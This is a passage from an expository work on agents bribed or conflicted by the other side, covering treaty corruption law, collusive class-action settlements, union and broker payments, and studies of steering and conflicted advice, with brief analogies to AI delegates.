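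This worked better for the Creeks than waiting for proof of bribery, because they recovered some of the land within a year. But it produced no official ruling that corruption could undo a treaty.

### Why lawyers disagreed about a rule against bribed treaties

A rule on the corruption of negotiators finally entered a general treaty as Article 50 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). If one negotiating state obtains another's consent by directly or indirectly corrupting the other's representative, the wronged state may invoke the corruption to invalidate its consent. The convention came into force in 1980 and has 116 parties.

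The International Law Commission, which drafted the article, almost left it out. Its 1963 draft covered fraud and coercion but had no separate provision on corruption. In 1966 a drafting committee added a paragraph under which consent obtained by corrupting a representative would have no legal effect. Several members thought the paragraph would do more harm than good, though nobody in the debate defended bribery.

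Eduardo Jiménez de Aréchaga of Uruguay raised the most practical objections. He argued that even if investigators could prove an envoy had accepted a favour, they would struggle to prove that the envoy would otherwise have refused to sign. A court could not infer the favour's influence from a lopsided treaty either, he argued, because the Commission had already decided that an unequal bargain did not invalidate a treaty.

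He also saw how a government might abuse the rule. A state that wanted to escape a treaty could point to favours its envoy had received, and the envoy might be patriotic enough to confess to corruption. The draft did not specify who had to pay the bribe, so a private company's gift to one envoy over a minor clause could have invalidated a long treaty that everyone else had negotiated honestly. A third country could even bribe an envoy to get the treaty annulled.

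Other members thought the injured state was partly responsible. Erik Castrén of Finland mentioned the argument that a government which entrusts negotiations to dishonest people has only itself to blame. Senjin Tsuruoka of Japan added that the rule would work only if both states agreed that corruption had occurred, in which case they could simply amend the treaty. Herbert Briggs of the United States said that money would certainly count as corruption, but asked whether support in an election to a United Nations body would too. He also pointed out that there was no recorded case of a treaty being invalidated because of corruption.

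Supporters questioned what that silence proved. De Luna argued that European writers had regarded treaties obtained by bribery as valid when the other party was not one of the "civilized nations", so they had no reason to record such cases as violations. He expected bribery to be a more common problem in future than fraud or coercion, especially for newly independent states. Grigory Tunkin of the Soviet Union likewise wanted the rule to protect weak states from powerful ones. De Luna replied to concerns about proof that every other ground of invalidity was hard to prove too.

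De Luna proposed defining corruption as accepting an offer, promise or gift, before expressing consent, as an inducement to consent in a particular way. This definition would have covered an envoy who accepted the promise of a later job, but not one who expected a job from the other side without having been offered it.

The final version met many of the objections. In the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties with commentaries* (1966), the jurists explained that they had chosen the strong word "corruption" to exclude small courtesies and favours. Only acts calculated to influence the representative substantially would count, and the complaining state would have to trace them to another negotiating state. A bribe from a company acting on its own would not be enough. (Jiménez de Aréchaga had noted a similar distinction in French private law, where courts upheld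 a contract if an outsider, and not the other party, had bribed the agent.)

The Commission also treated bribery more mildly than threats. A treaty obtained by bribery stands unless the wronged state objects, whereas consent obtained by coercing the representative personally has no legal effect. Such coercion includes threatening to ruin an envoy's career by revealing a private indiscretion. Humphrey Waldock, the British jurist in charge of the draft, doubted that blackmail and corruption were so different as ways of getting a signature. The two can overlap, since a state that has bribed an envoy can later threaten to expose the bribe.

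### Why states rarely invoke corruption

Even Jiménez de Aréchaga, who opposed the new paragraph, accepted that states had obtained treaties by corruption, and de Luna said that there had been cases much more recent than the nineteenth century. Kolb's statement in *The Law of Treaties* that there are no recorded cases of corruption in the making of treaties is therefore too strong as a claim about all of history. Briggs made the narrower claim that no state had ever got a treaty invalidated on this ground. That is true even of Indian Springs, because Adams and the Senate took care to give a different reason.

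Kolb's explanation for the lack of cases is more convincing. A government that discovers the bribe in time can refuse to ratify the treaty, so it doesn't need Article 50. The article matters mostly for agreements that bind a state as soon as its representative signs. Reuter had said in the debate that a general duty to ratify treaties would have helped prevent corruption, but most of the Commission, himself included, had decided against imposing one.

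A second approval is one of the simpler protections against a captured delegate, whether a diplomat or a program, because the payer then has to corrupt or deceive the reviewer as well. But a reviewer can reject only what looks wrong, and the captured delegate may be the reviewer's only source of information.

### The treaty that nobody signed

Archives can prove that a payment was made and sometimes what the payer wanted, as with McIntosh's letter to Ross. Whether the payment tilted the treaty is much harder to establish, because there is no way to compare the actual treaty with the one a loyal delegate would have signed at the same moment. Earlier drafts and instructions can narrow the possibilities by showing what a government was prepared to accept, but a loyal envoy might also have failed to get the best available terms.

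The 1825 and 1826 treaties covered much of the same land, so comparing them gives unusually good evidence of how much side deals changed the terms. Even so, the effect could be anywhere from three million acres plus some money to the entire sale. The effect of the gifts to Talleyrand is harder still to assess, because historians cannot rerun his negotiations without them. A tester with access to an AI delegate can repeat the same negotiation and change only who stands to gain.

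The surviving cases are also a poor sample, because someone who accepts a bribe has much more reason to burn the letter than someone who refuses. Governments may also prefer silence. Reuter told the Commission that some governments had evidence of a private company corrupting their officials but hesitated to use it in court, for fear that it would count against them. The Senate considered the Creek treaty under an order of secrecy, which it lifted only after the final vote. Unwritten favours, such as an understanding about a future post, are likely to be missing altogether.

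Even official papers contain mistakes. The Senate's record gives the final vote on the 1826 treaty as 30 to 4 but lists seven senators against. The printed 1825 treaty includes a document, dated almost three months after McIntosh's death, in which Creek chiefs gave him the Indian Springs land. Neither mistake changes the story much, but a wrong date on a payment could make a bribe look like a reward, or the reverse.

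For these reasons, nobody can calculate from the known cases how often diplomats took bribes or how often the bribes worked. McIntosh's dealings are well documented largely because the other Creek leaders rejected the treaty, which led to a federal investigation. Without that investigation, the $25,000 might look like an ordinary payment for a resort.

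## What court records show about lawyers, union officials and brokers paid by the other side

The evidence that a diplomat was bribed is often just a stray letter. American class actions are better documented, because the two sides must show a judge both the settlement terms and the lawyer's fee.

### Why a class cannot supervise its lawyer

In a class action, one person or a small group sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Suppose a company has overcharged a million customers by $20 each. Nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20, but the customers' combined claims are worth $20 million. The customers are the class, and the lawyer who represents them all is called class counsel. Once a judge approves a settlement, every member who has not opted out normally loses the right to sue over the same wrong.

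*Aggregation as Disempowerment* (Erichson, 2016) compares a class action to a corporation, where the shareholders own the business but the managers control it. Class members own the claims, but the lawyer decides what to accept for them. A member with $20 at stake has little reason to read the settlement agreement, let alone fight it. In a suit against three headset makers, notices reached about 80% of a class of millions, and 715 members validly opted out and 50 objected (Hawkins, 2011, *In re Bluetooth Headset Products Liability Litigation*).

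In a class action, the few named plaintiffs are supposed to look after the interests of everyone else in the class, but they may have ties to the lawyer. In a case against the electronics retailer RadioShack, the lead plaintiff worked for class counsel's former firm, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor.

A court also has to certify the class, which means agreeing that the claims are similar enough to handle together. Erichson notes that courts now certify most class actions only for settlement. The defendant bargains with a lawyer who hopes to represent the class, and the two then ask the judge to certify it and approve their deal. The lawyer may therefore need the defendant's cooperation to become class counsel.

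### Why the defendant ignores the split

A defendant cares about the total it pays, and much less about how the class and its lawyer divide the money. Suppose a loyal lawyer could get $8 million for the class and a $2 million fee. The defendant might propose something else:

| | Loyal bargain | Tilted bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Class receives | $8 million | $5 million |
| Lawyer receives | $2 million | $3.5 million |
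| Defendant pays | $10 million | $8.5 million |

The defendant and the lawyer each gain $1.5 million, and the class loses $3 million. As at Indian Springs, the delegate's reward comes out of money that should have gone to the principal.

Unlike a briber, the defendant pays the legal fee openly in cash, so the payment involves little of the waste that Laffont and Tirole assumed. The lawyer can also ask a court to enforce an approved fee, which someone promised a bribe cannot do. The main obstacle is the judge, who must find the settlement "fair, reasonable, and adequate" and the fee reasonable.

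One remedy is to pay the lawyer a percentage of what the class recovers. The formula matters, as *A Primer on Class Auctions* (Coffee, 2001) showed with cases in which judges had asked law firms to bid for the job of class counsel. In a price-fixing case over lysine, an amino acid, the winning firm offered to take 20% of the first $5 million, 15% of the next $10 million and 10% of the next $10 million. It would earn nothing on any recovery above $25 million, and the case settled for just over that amount.

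In a case against auction houses, the law firm that won the bidding to represent the class agreed to take no fee on the first $400 million and 25% of anything above that. The average bid had set the no-fee threshold at only about $100 million, but the firm recovered more than $500 million. Coffee believed that the formula helped to produce this result, but called the early evidence fragmentary. He also warned that if the defendants had refused to pay more than $300 million, the firm would have earned nothing from a settlement that might have been better for the class than a risky trial. The property seller's minimum price in Cai and Cont's model carries the same risk.

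### The reverse auction

A defendant facing several class actions over the same conduct can choose which lawyer to settle with. In a reverse auction, it picks the one who will accept the least for the class. Once a court approves the settlement, the stronger lawyers' cases end too, so a lawyer who refuses a low offer may lose the whole case to a rival who accepts it.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, described this practice in an opinion excerpted in Wisconsin Law Journal's *Cheryl Reynolds, et al. v. Beneficial National Bank, et al* (2002). The tax preparer H&R Block and Beneficial National Bank had made high-interest loans to customers waiting for tax refunds, 17 million of them according to Quimbee's *Reynolds v. Beneficial National Bank*. A Texas class action that could have sought up to $2 billion was already set for trial. The defendants instead settled with three solo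 lawyers and one law firm, and agreed to pay them up to $4.25 million. Sanders's *$25 million class settlement thrown out* reports a $25 million settlement, which comes to about $1.50 per borrower.

The trial judge approved the deal and blocked the Texas case. The Seventh Circuit reversed the approval in 2002 and ordered the judge to lift the block. It found the circumstances suspicious enough to call for a closer look, but found no proof of an actual reverse auction. The $2 billion was the most the Texas plaintiffs might have asked for, so we can't infer from it what a loyal lawyer would have obtained.

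A later case left better evidence of the lawyers' motives. In 2013 two businesses sued the owner of the Tampa Bay Buccaneers, an American football team, over unsolicited faxes to more than 180,000 recipients. According to Balch's *11th Circuit axes class action settlement* (2017), settlement talks stalled, and a lawyer left the firm handling the case to join a competitor. Lawyers at the new firm emailed each other about undercutting the first suit by filing their own with a different plaintiff. They filed it in 2016 and settled two days later for $19.5 million. Lexis Legal News (2017) reported that this was tens of millions less than the first group wanted.

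The Buccaneers also agreed not to argue that the new plaintiffs had sued too late. This gave the new plaintiffs a personal reason to settle that the first group, which did not have the same deadline problem, lacked. The Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, concluded that the new lawyers had "deliberately underbid" their rivals to collect fees for a fraction of the work, as quoted by JD Supra.

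In its narrower formal ruling, the court reversed the trial judge's refusal to let the first plaintiffs join the second case (Justia, *Technology Training Assoc. v. Buccaneers Limited Partnership*, 2017). To join, they only had to show that the people settling might not represent them adequately. The $19.5 million came to roughly $100 per recipient before fees, which could look generous to anyone who didn't know about the other case.

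### A promise not to contest the fee

A defendant can offer not to oppose class counsel's fee request, even when there is no rival lawyer to play off against them. Under this agreement, called a clear-sailing clause, the judge hears no objection from the one party with both the knowledge and the money to argue that the fee is too high.

The Bluetooth settlement had such a clause. Plaintiffs alleged that the makers had failed to warn buyers of the risk of hearing loss, and sought the $70 to $150 that each headset cost. The parties agreed on the following terms:

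- **Class members:** no money.
- **Four non-profit organisations:** $100,000 in total.
- **Nine named plaintiffs:** up to $12,000 between them.
- **Class counsel:** up to $800,000 in fees, plus up to $50,000 in costs.
- **Notices to the class:** up to $1.2 million.

The makers also promised to publish safety information, but they had already added new warnings to their websites and manuals before the last settlement talks. The lawyers' fee was 83.2% of what the defendants were prepared to spend, excluding the cost of notices. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, normally treats 25% as a reasonable share, which would have been $240,500.

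Another term, known as a kicker, gave the defendants back any fee money the judge disallowed. This gave the judge less reason to check the fee. The trial judge saw no need for an exact calculation, partly because cutting the fee would not have given the class or the non-profits any more money.

Hawkins, writing for the Ninth Circuit, listed three warning signs of possible collusion, all present in the Bluetooth settlement: a disproportionate share for the lawyers, a clear-sailing clause and a kicker. A retired judge had mediated the negotiations, but the court held that a mediator's presence did not prove the result was fair. It did not find that anyone had colluded, but it set aside both the settlement and the fee and told the trial judge to reconsider them.

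### Relief that costs little and helps little

A lawyer can also justify a large fee by making the settlement look bigger than it is. In the RadioShack case, the company had illegally printed payment cards' expiry dates on customers' receipts. About 83,000 people claimed $10 coupons, and the lawyers were to receive just under $1 million. The trial judge added the coupons, the fee and $2.2 million in administrative costs together, and concluded that the lawyers were getting a respectable 25% of about $4 million.

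Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit rejected this calculation because class members do not benefit from the money a defendant spends on postage and paperwork. Excluding those costs, the fee was more than half the total, even if every coupon was worth its full $10. Posner thought the coupons were worth less, because some customers would forget them or use them on items that cost less than $10.

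In another of Erichson's examples, Gillette settled a suit over its Duracell batteries partly by promising to remove a disputed claim from the packaging of a product it no longer sold. Class members received $344,850 in cash, while the lawyers received $5.68 million in fees and costs. They defended their fee as 10% of a settlement they valued at $50 million, and an appeal court upheld it.

Facebook settled a privacy suit for $9.5 million, and $6.5 million of that went to set up a new foundation with a Facebook representative on its three-person board. Ordinary class members received no money. The courts approved that settlement too, although Chief Justice John Roberts criticised its terms when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

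Posner was harsher in a 2016 case about the pharmacy chain Walgreens, where shareholders received some extra information about a merger and their lawyers asked for fees. He called a class action that pays the lawyers and does nothing for the class "no better than a racket". In an earlier case over dietary supplements, Posner had inferred that both sides wanted few customers to file claims, because the seller would pay out less and have more left to offer the lawyers.

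Erichson approves of this approach because it examines the lawyers' interests instead of looking for a conspiracy. A lawyer who knows what the defendant wants can offer it without ever discussing a side deal. Judges who demand proof of an agreement will therefore miss some of the settlements that harm the class most.

### In defence of class settlements

A low payment may simply mean that the claim was weak. The Bluetooth plaintiffs did not claim that anyone had lost their hearing, and the trial judge thought the makers had significant defences. There was no evidence that RadioShack's receipts had led to identity theft. Posner recommended a modest settlement in that case because RadioShack's finances were so poor that a larger one might have helped to bankrupt the company.

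Bloomberg Law Reports' *Did Bluetooth Headsets Further Damage the Class Action Settlement Process* (2011) warned that the Ninth Circuit's scrutiny could block good deals along with bad ones, because some settlements that give lawyers more than the class are neither collusive nor undesirable. If a lawyer spends $800,000 worth of time investigating a doubtful claim and finds that it is worth only $100,000, the fee looks outrageous next to the recovery, but refusing to pay it would discourage lawyers from investigating similar cases. The Bluetooth trial judge believed that the lawyers' hours were worth more than $800,000, though less than the $1.6 million they claimed.

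This defence explains a low total better than it explains a lopsided split. If the Bluetooth makers were willing to spend $962,000 to end a weak case, it still isn't obvious why the class should get none of it. The kicker is harder to defend, because returning unused fees to the defendants doesn't pay for the lawyers' work.

Judges review the terms of class settlements, a safeguard most principals can't count on. They consider the strength of the case, the risks of a trial, the evidence gathered so far and any objections from the class. In 1997 and 1999 the Supreme Court rejected two large settlements of future asbestos claims. But if no one argues against a settlement, the judge may have to find its flaws alone, and Erichson thinks trial judges are too ready to approve settlements. He still considers class actions essential and says his examples do not show that all settlements are bad.

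### When the other side hires the lawyer

The payments in *Johnson v. Nextel* were much more direct. About 587 employees hired the law firm Leeds, Morelli & Brown to bring discrimination claims against the telephone company Nextel, and promised the firm a third of whatever it recovered. In September 2000 the firm signed an agreement with Nextel. The Second Circuit's *Johnson v. Nextel Communications, Inc* (2011) gives the terms:

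1. Nextel would pay the firm $2 million if all the clients dropped their pending cases and accepted a private process ending in binding arbitration. They also had to give up jury trials and punitive damages.
2. It would pay another $1.5 million when half the claims were resolved, and $2 million when the rest were. The last payment would shrink if the work took more than 45 weeks.
3. It would then hire the firm as a consultant for two years, for a further $2 million.

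None of this $7.5 million depended on the clients receiving anything. Under the original one-third fee, the firm would have had to win them $22.5 million, or about $38,000 each, to earn as much. It had to process more than 13 claims a week to finish within 45 weeks. The firm also promised not to represent anyone else with a claim against Nextel or refer them to another lawyer.

Fourteen clients refused to sign. Nextel held back $20,000 for each of them to cover the cost of fighting or settling their cases, and agreed to give the firm whatever was left. The firm therefore stood to gain if those fourteen people won little or nothing.

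According to the complaint, the clients received only the signature page and a summary of the agreement. The summary mentioned the consulting job and called it a conflict of interest, but did not give the amounts or conditions of the payments. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that the clients could not validly consent to such a conflict. The court reasoned that their lawyer could not give them independent advice about it, and that hiring a second lawyer to explain the first lawyer's deal would defeat the purpose of having a lawyer.

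The drafters of the treaty convention doubted that anyone could prove what a loyal envoy would have done. The court addressed the same problem by presuming that the clients had lost money, because neither Nextel nor the firm would have signed unless each expected to do better than under vigorous, loyal representation. This presumption does not establish the size of the loss, but it spares the principal from having to prove at the outset that there was one.

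The 2011 ruling only let the case go ahead, and at that stage the judges had to assume that the clients' allegations were true. Both the firm and Nextel had obtained opinion letters from experts in legal ethics, according to Courthouse News. In 2015 the Second Circuit ruled that the former clients could not sue as a class, because they came from 27 states with different laws. According to Justia's *Johnson v. Nextel Communications Inc* (2015), clients in Colorado might have lost their claims by signing the waivers.

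### Fiat Chrysler and the United Auto Workers

Union officials are also delegates, since they bargain over pay and conditions for thousands of workers. American law makes it a crime for an employer to give them money, with narrow exceptions, so prosecutors do not have to show that a payment changed a contract.

In 2021 the American arm of the carmaker Fiat Chrysler pleaded guilty to conspiring to break this law. It admitted illegally paying officers of the United Auto Workers more than $3.5 million between 2009 and 2016, and was fined $30 million. Much of the money passed through a training centre that the company funded and ran jointly with the union. Some of it paid off the mortgage of General Holiefield, the union vice-president responsible for bargaining with the company. Holiefield died in 2015, before prosecutors brought charges. Alphons Iacobelli, who had led labour relations for Fiat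 Chrysler, was sentenced to five and a half years in prison, and Holiefield's successor, Norwood Jewell, to 15 months.

The guilty pleas established that the company had made the payments, but not whether they affected the contracts. Prosecutors said the company wanted concessions in return. The company and the union denied that the payments had affected bargaining, and the union pointed out that its members had voted on the contracts. But the members, like a government ratifying a treaty, could judge only the contract presented to them.

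General Motors, a competitor, sued Fiat Chrysler in 2019, alleging that the bribes had bought cheaper labour and raised General Motors's costs. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2020 because the alleged harm was too indirect, and an appeal court agreed in 2022. Neither court had to decide whether the bribes had changed the contract terms.

### Secret commissions in English law

English law also doesn't require the principal to prove that the delegate favored the other side, provided that the delegate is a fiduciary, someone who has taken on a duty of undivided loyalty. A fiduciary must hand over to the principal any secret commission from the other side, even if the principal got a good price.

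In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), investors had bought the Monte Carlo Grand Hotel for €211.5 million. The seller paid their adviser, Cedar, €10 million under a separate agreement that Cedar failed to disclose properly to the investors. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the investors from the moment Cedar received it. Ownership is better for a principal than an ordinary debt because the principal can claim the money ahead of most creditors if the delegate goes bankrupt, and can claim any gains if the delegate has invested it.

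The outcome then depends on who counts as a fiduciary. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court decided three cases, known as *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, about car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and collected commissions from the lenders. The court held that the dealers were not fiduciaries. A dealer is openly trying to sell a car at a profit, and arranging the loan is part of the sale, so the customer cannot reasonably expect the dealer to set that interest aside. Because the dealers owed no duty of loyalty, the commissions were not bribes in the legal sense, and the dealers did not have to hand them over.

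One of the customers, Marcus Johnson, still won under a separate consumer-credit law that lets courts correct unfair lending relationships. The lender had paid the dealer £1,650.95, 55% of the total he was due to pay for the credit. The documents also hid the dealer's commercial tie to the lender. The court awarded Johnson the commission plus interest.

Under the two rulings, a buyer's adviser who secretly takes €10 million loses all of it, while a seller who helps a customer choose a loan may keep a commission the customer never noticed. An app that finds and negotiates a purchase could resemble either the adviser or the seller, depending on what its maker has promised.

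### Which cases reach a court

All of these records exist because somebody had a reason to complain and knew enough to do so. A competing law firm exposed the emails in the Buccaneers case because it stood to lose its own suit. Only seven people in a class of millions appealed the Bluetooth settlement. The Nextel clients did not sue until 2006, about five years after settling their claims.

Such a sample can mislead badly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 settlements are tilted, and 5% of the tilted ones and 0.5% of the fair ones are appealed. The appeal courts then see 50 tilted settlements and 45 fair ones. A reader of their opinions would think that more than half of all settlements were tilted, when the true share is 10%, and would never hear of the other 950 tilted ones.

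We therefore cannot estimate how common capture is from appeal-court opinions, and not all of the cases here prove that it occurred. In *Reynolds* and *Bluetooth* the courts found warning signs and asked for a closer look. The Buccaneers ruling concerned who could take part in the case, and the 2011 Nextel ruling rested on allegations. Fiat Chrysler's guilty plea is firmer evidence of payment, but it came from a criminal investigation with powers that few principals have. Court records, like the diplomatic archives, probably also omit most unspoken expectations of future work.

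## What statistics and experiments show about advisers with divided interests

Court records leave out deals that nobody complained about, but records of ordinary transactions include them. Economists compare deals in which an adviser had a reason to favour someone other than the client with similar deals in which the adviser had no such reason. They treat the average difference in outcomes as an estimate of the effect of the divided interest. It is hard to make sure that the deals are otherwise similar.

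### Estate agents who sell their own homes

The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared the prices American estate agents got for their own homes with the prices they got for clients' homes. Agents selling their own homes keep the whole benefit of holding out for a better offer, so these sales suggest what agents can achieve when fully motivated. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, made the same comparison in Phoenix and Atlanta. Like earlier researchers, they found at first that agents' own homes sold for 3–4% more.

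*Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) describes a typical arrangement in which the seller's agency receives 2.5% of the sale price and the individual agent keeps 60% of that. Under this arrangement, selling a $500,000 home for 3.5% more would bring in an extra $17,500, of which the agent would earn about $260. With so little to gain from waiting, an agent may recommend the first decent offer even when there is no side deal.

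But agents may own nicer homes. A sales database usually records the number of bedrooms but may miss a new kitchen or a good view, which the written description often mentions. When Liu and colleagues included the wording of the descriptions in their analysis, the premium disappeared. They concluded that earlier studies had mistaken the quality of the homes for an abuse of inside knowledge. However, agents may also write better descriptions for their own homes, in which case adjusting for the wording would hide part of the effect.

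Another study, *Asymmetric Information and Personal Affiliations in Brokered Housing Transactions*, found that sellers with an estate agent's licence got about 1.6% more for their homes, or $3,200. Unlicensed sellers with a licensed spouse, parent or sibling did about as well. The gap was smaller where public property records were more informative, which suggests that inside knowledge does matter. Across these studies, the estimated loss to an ordinary client ranges from nothing to 4% of the price.

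### Homes that pay the buyer's agent less

American home sellers have traditionally paid the buyer's agent as well as their own. A seller offered a percentage of the price to whichever agent brought a buyer, and listed the offer in the local Multiple Listing Service (MLS), the database that agents use to find homes. In the period Barwick and colleagues studied, agents could see the offer but buyers could not. An agent could therefore earn more by steering clients towards homes with higher commissions.

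Barwick and colleagues examined 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. About 59% offered the buyer's agent 2.5%, and 31% offered 2%. They counted anything below 2.5% as a low commission and asked whether homes with low commissions sold less easily. If agents cared only about their clients, the commission should have made no difference, since buyers didn't know about it.

It did make a difference. About 65% of all the listed homes sold, and low-commission homes were less likely to sell in every comparison:

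| What the comparison adjusts for | Shortfall in the chance of a sale |
|---|---|
| Local market and time of year | 9 percentage points |
| The above, plus the home's recorded features | 7 points |
| The above, comparing different listings of the same home | 9 points |
| The above, plus the seller's patience | 6 points |
| The above, plus the quality of the seller's agent and agency | 5 points |

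The low-commission homes that did sell took about 12% longer, but their prices were almost the same.

A patient seller might both choose a cheap agency and hold out for a high price, so Barwick and colleagues measured patience by comparing each asking price with the price that the home's features predicted. A poorly paid listing agent might also make less effort, so they paired homes that the same agent had listed in the same year. The listing agent's commissions on the paired homes were within $500 of each other, but the offers to the buyer's agent differed. The homes that offered the buyer's agent less still sold less often.

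This comes close to a paired test, which compares a delegate's results in two cases that differ only in who would gain from a biased result. The paired homes were never identical, so some doubt remains. But the problem was also worse in neighbourhoods where more competing homes offered high commissions, as one would expect if agents were choosing between them.

Here the agents' bias affected which deals took place but had little effect on the price. The study measures the harm to sellers who offered agents less, but the harm to buyers is harder to determine. Buyers would not have known that the agent had steered them. One who missed a suitable home but bought an equally good one for the same money lost little, while another may have settled for a longer commute.

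Steering also helps explain why competition did not bring commissions down. New agencies that charged low commissions were less likely to become large than those that charged high ones. A seller who offered the buyer's agent half a percentage point less risked having fewer visitors.

### What changed after the 2024 settlement

These rules have since changed. After a jury returned a $1.8 billion verdict in a lawsuit by home sellers, the National Association of Realtors, the main trade body for American estate agents, agreed to a settlement in 2024. The settlement banned offers to buyers' agents in the MLS and required buyers to sign an agreement with their agent. A federal appeals court upheld it on 19 August 2026, according to *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga* (Williams, 2026).

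Sellers can still pay the buyer's agent, and most seem to do so. *Nearly Two Years After the NAR Settlement, Compensation Hasn't Changed Much* (Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of agents who subscribe to a trade newsletter. Nearly 73% said the seller pays in most transactions, and 77.8% said buyers' agents typically earn 2.5% or more. Agents have an interest in describing high commissions as normal, but other evidence also suggests that commissions have not fallen much. The property company Redfin, quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, put the average buyer's agent commission at 2.43% in the second quarter of 2025, up from 2.38% a year earlier. Real Estate News (2026) described a consumer group's survey of 223 housing counsellors that found no significant fall.

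The rules did have some effects. Williams notes that commissions fell at first, and Burdick (2025) reported in *More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents* that a study found more people buying without an agent. Some states had required buyers to sign contracts with their agents even before the settlement, and Federal Reserve analysts (2025) found no effect on commissions in those states. According to RISMedia, the analysts also cited press reports that sellers' agents had found ways to share their offers outside the MLS.

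None of these figures measures steering directly. Agents could have stopped avoiding homes with low commissions while the average commission stayed the same. If the offers have moved to phone calls and private messages, it will be harder to repeat the Massachusetts study, which took each seller's offer from the MLS.

### Chief executives who negotiate the sale of their firm

When one company buys another, the target's chief executive usually bargains on behalf of its shareholders. The buyer may also offer the chief executive a bonus, a larger severance payment or a job. The shareholders care mostly about the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeds the market price of their shares.

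*What's In It For Me?* (Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack, 2001) studied what the chief executives of acquired firms received. The median gain was $4–5 million, and the mean was $8–11 million because a few received far more. The version published in 2004, which covers 311 American deals from 1995 to 1997, reported that shareholders received lower premiums when the chief executive got extraordinary personal treatment.

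A buyer could easily afford such a trade. Cutting the premium on a $1 billion company by one percentage point saves $10 million, enough to pay the median executive's gain twice over. Executives who took jobs with the buyer also gained less money from the deal, which suggests they accepted a job in place of some of the cash.

However, the payments roughly matched the future income the executives gave up, so they may have been compensation for losing a job. Eliezer Fich, a finance professor quoted in Exel Magazine's *Seeing Green* (2018), offers a different explanation for the low premiums. He found that when the chief executives of target companies receive bonuses, buyers pay less but also gain less from combining the two companies.

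An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose one merger would create $400 million of value and another $80 million, and each buyer offers half to the target's shareholders. In the smaller merger, the target's chief executive would lose a job worth $5 million and might block the deal unless paid a bonus. If the bonus prevents that, the shareholders receive $40 million they would otherwise have missed. A researcher comparing the two deals would see a bonus alongside the lower premium and might wrongly conclude that the executive had accepted a low price in return for the bonus.

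The evidence that later jobs sway executives is weaker still. *Do Target CEOs Sell Out Their Shareholders to Keep Their Job* found no sign that shareholders received a lower premium when the buyer kept the chief executive. Buyers were more likely to keep executives whose firms had performed well, so a job offer may have reflected competence. These studies justify suspicion of unusual personal payments, but they do not show that the typical executive accepts a worse deal for shareholders in exchange for a new job.

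### Life insurance agents and trained shoppers

Sales records do not usually show what the client asked for. In an audit study, trained shoppers pose as clients, so the researchers know what each one needs. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) used this method with life insurance agents in India. The shoppers said they were interested in a policy, asked for a recommendation and recorded the answer.

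The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products with high commissions. These products were also strictly dominated, meaning the customer could have bought something else that was better in every case, so a difference in taste can't excuse the advice. According to a policy memo by IFMR LEAD (2011), agents gave poor advice in the first 299 visits and recommended plans combining insurance with investment, which paid them substantially higher commissions.

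Some agents may not have understood the products they recommended. Agents also tended to agree with whatever an uninformed customer already believed, even when it was wrong. They could have done so out of ignorance or to make a sale. Their response to a rule change is better evidence of their motives. According to the 2013 version of the paper, when agents had to disclose the commission on one kind of product, they recommended other high-commission products that had no disclosure requirement. An agent who recommended a product out of ignorance would have had little reason to switch.

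The audit shows how ordinary agents behaved when they thought nobody was checking. Each shopper's visit ended with a recommendation, so the audit could not measure how many real customers would have followed it or how much they would have lost.

### Aid to countries on the UN Security Council

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members and ten rotating members that serve two-year terms. A government that wants a resolution to pass has a reason to win over the rotating members while they can vote. *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006) compared the aid countries received during their terms with what they received at other times. American aid rose by 59% when a country joined the Council, and UN aid rose by 8%.

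Several details suggest that votes were bought. The increase was larger in years with important diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more. The researchers identified those years by counting New York Times stories about the Council, according to Marginal Revolution's *Bribery at the UN* (2006). Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes* reports that annual aid to developing countries with temporary seats rose by 166% in the busiest periods. The extra UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, its children's fund, where the United States has had considerable influence.

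Game Theory 101's *Bribery on the Security Council* lists other explanations for the extra aid. A seat might draw attention to a country's problems, or countries that are active abroad might both receive more aid and win more seats. But aid fell back as soon as the term ended. Attention would probably have faded more slowly, and an active foreign policy would have brought in aid before and after the term too.

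A third possibility is that the United States was buying general goodwill, hoping that a friendly member would help later. Aid figures cannot distinguish this from an agreement to vote a certain way, because the money would arrive at the same time in both cases. They also cannot show how the country would have voted without the money.

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* goes further by linking aid to the votes that members cast between 1960 and 2015. It argues that the United States uses its own aid budget to reward governments that Americans like, and rewards less popular ones through the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, to make the favour less visible to Americans. This would hide a side deal from the payer's own public. Even here, a government that already agreed with the United States might vote with it anyway and receive aid for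 other reasons.

It is also unclear whom such a deal would betray. The aid goes to the country that casts the vote. If its government weighs the money against the resolution, the deal is more like an old European subsidy than a minister's pension. An ambassador who votes as instructed has not been captured. But rotating members win their seats as candidates of regional groups, and their neighbours may expect them to consider the region's interests too. The government may also spend the aid on its own supporters while the rest of the country bears the consequences of the vote.

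### Telling the client about the conflict

Many rules let an adviser take money from the other side as long as the client knows about it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this kind of disclosure in a laboratory. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen it better. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In some rounds with conflicted advisers, the volunteers learned about the conflict.

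*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest could leave the volunteers who received the advice worse off. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough, even when they knew why the adviser might exaggerate. Advisers exaggerated more when their conflict was disclosed, partly because they expected the volunteers to discount what they said. They also felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

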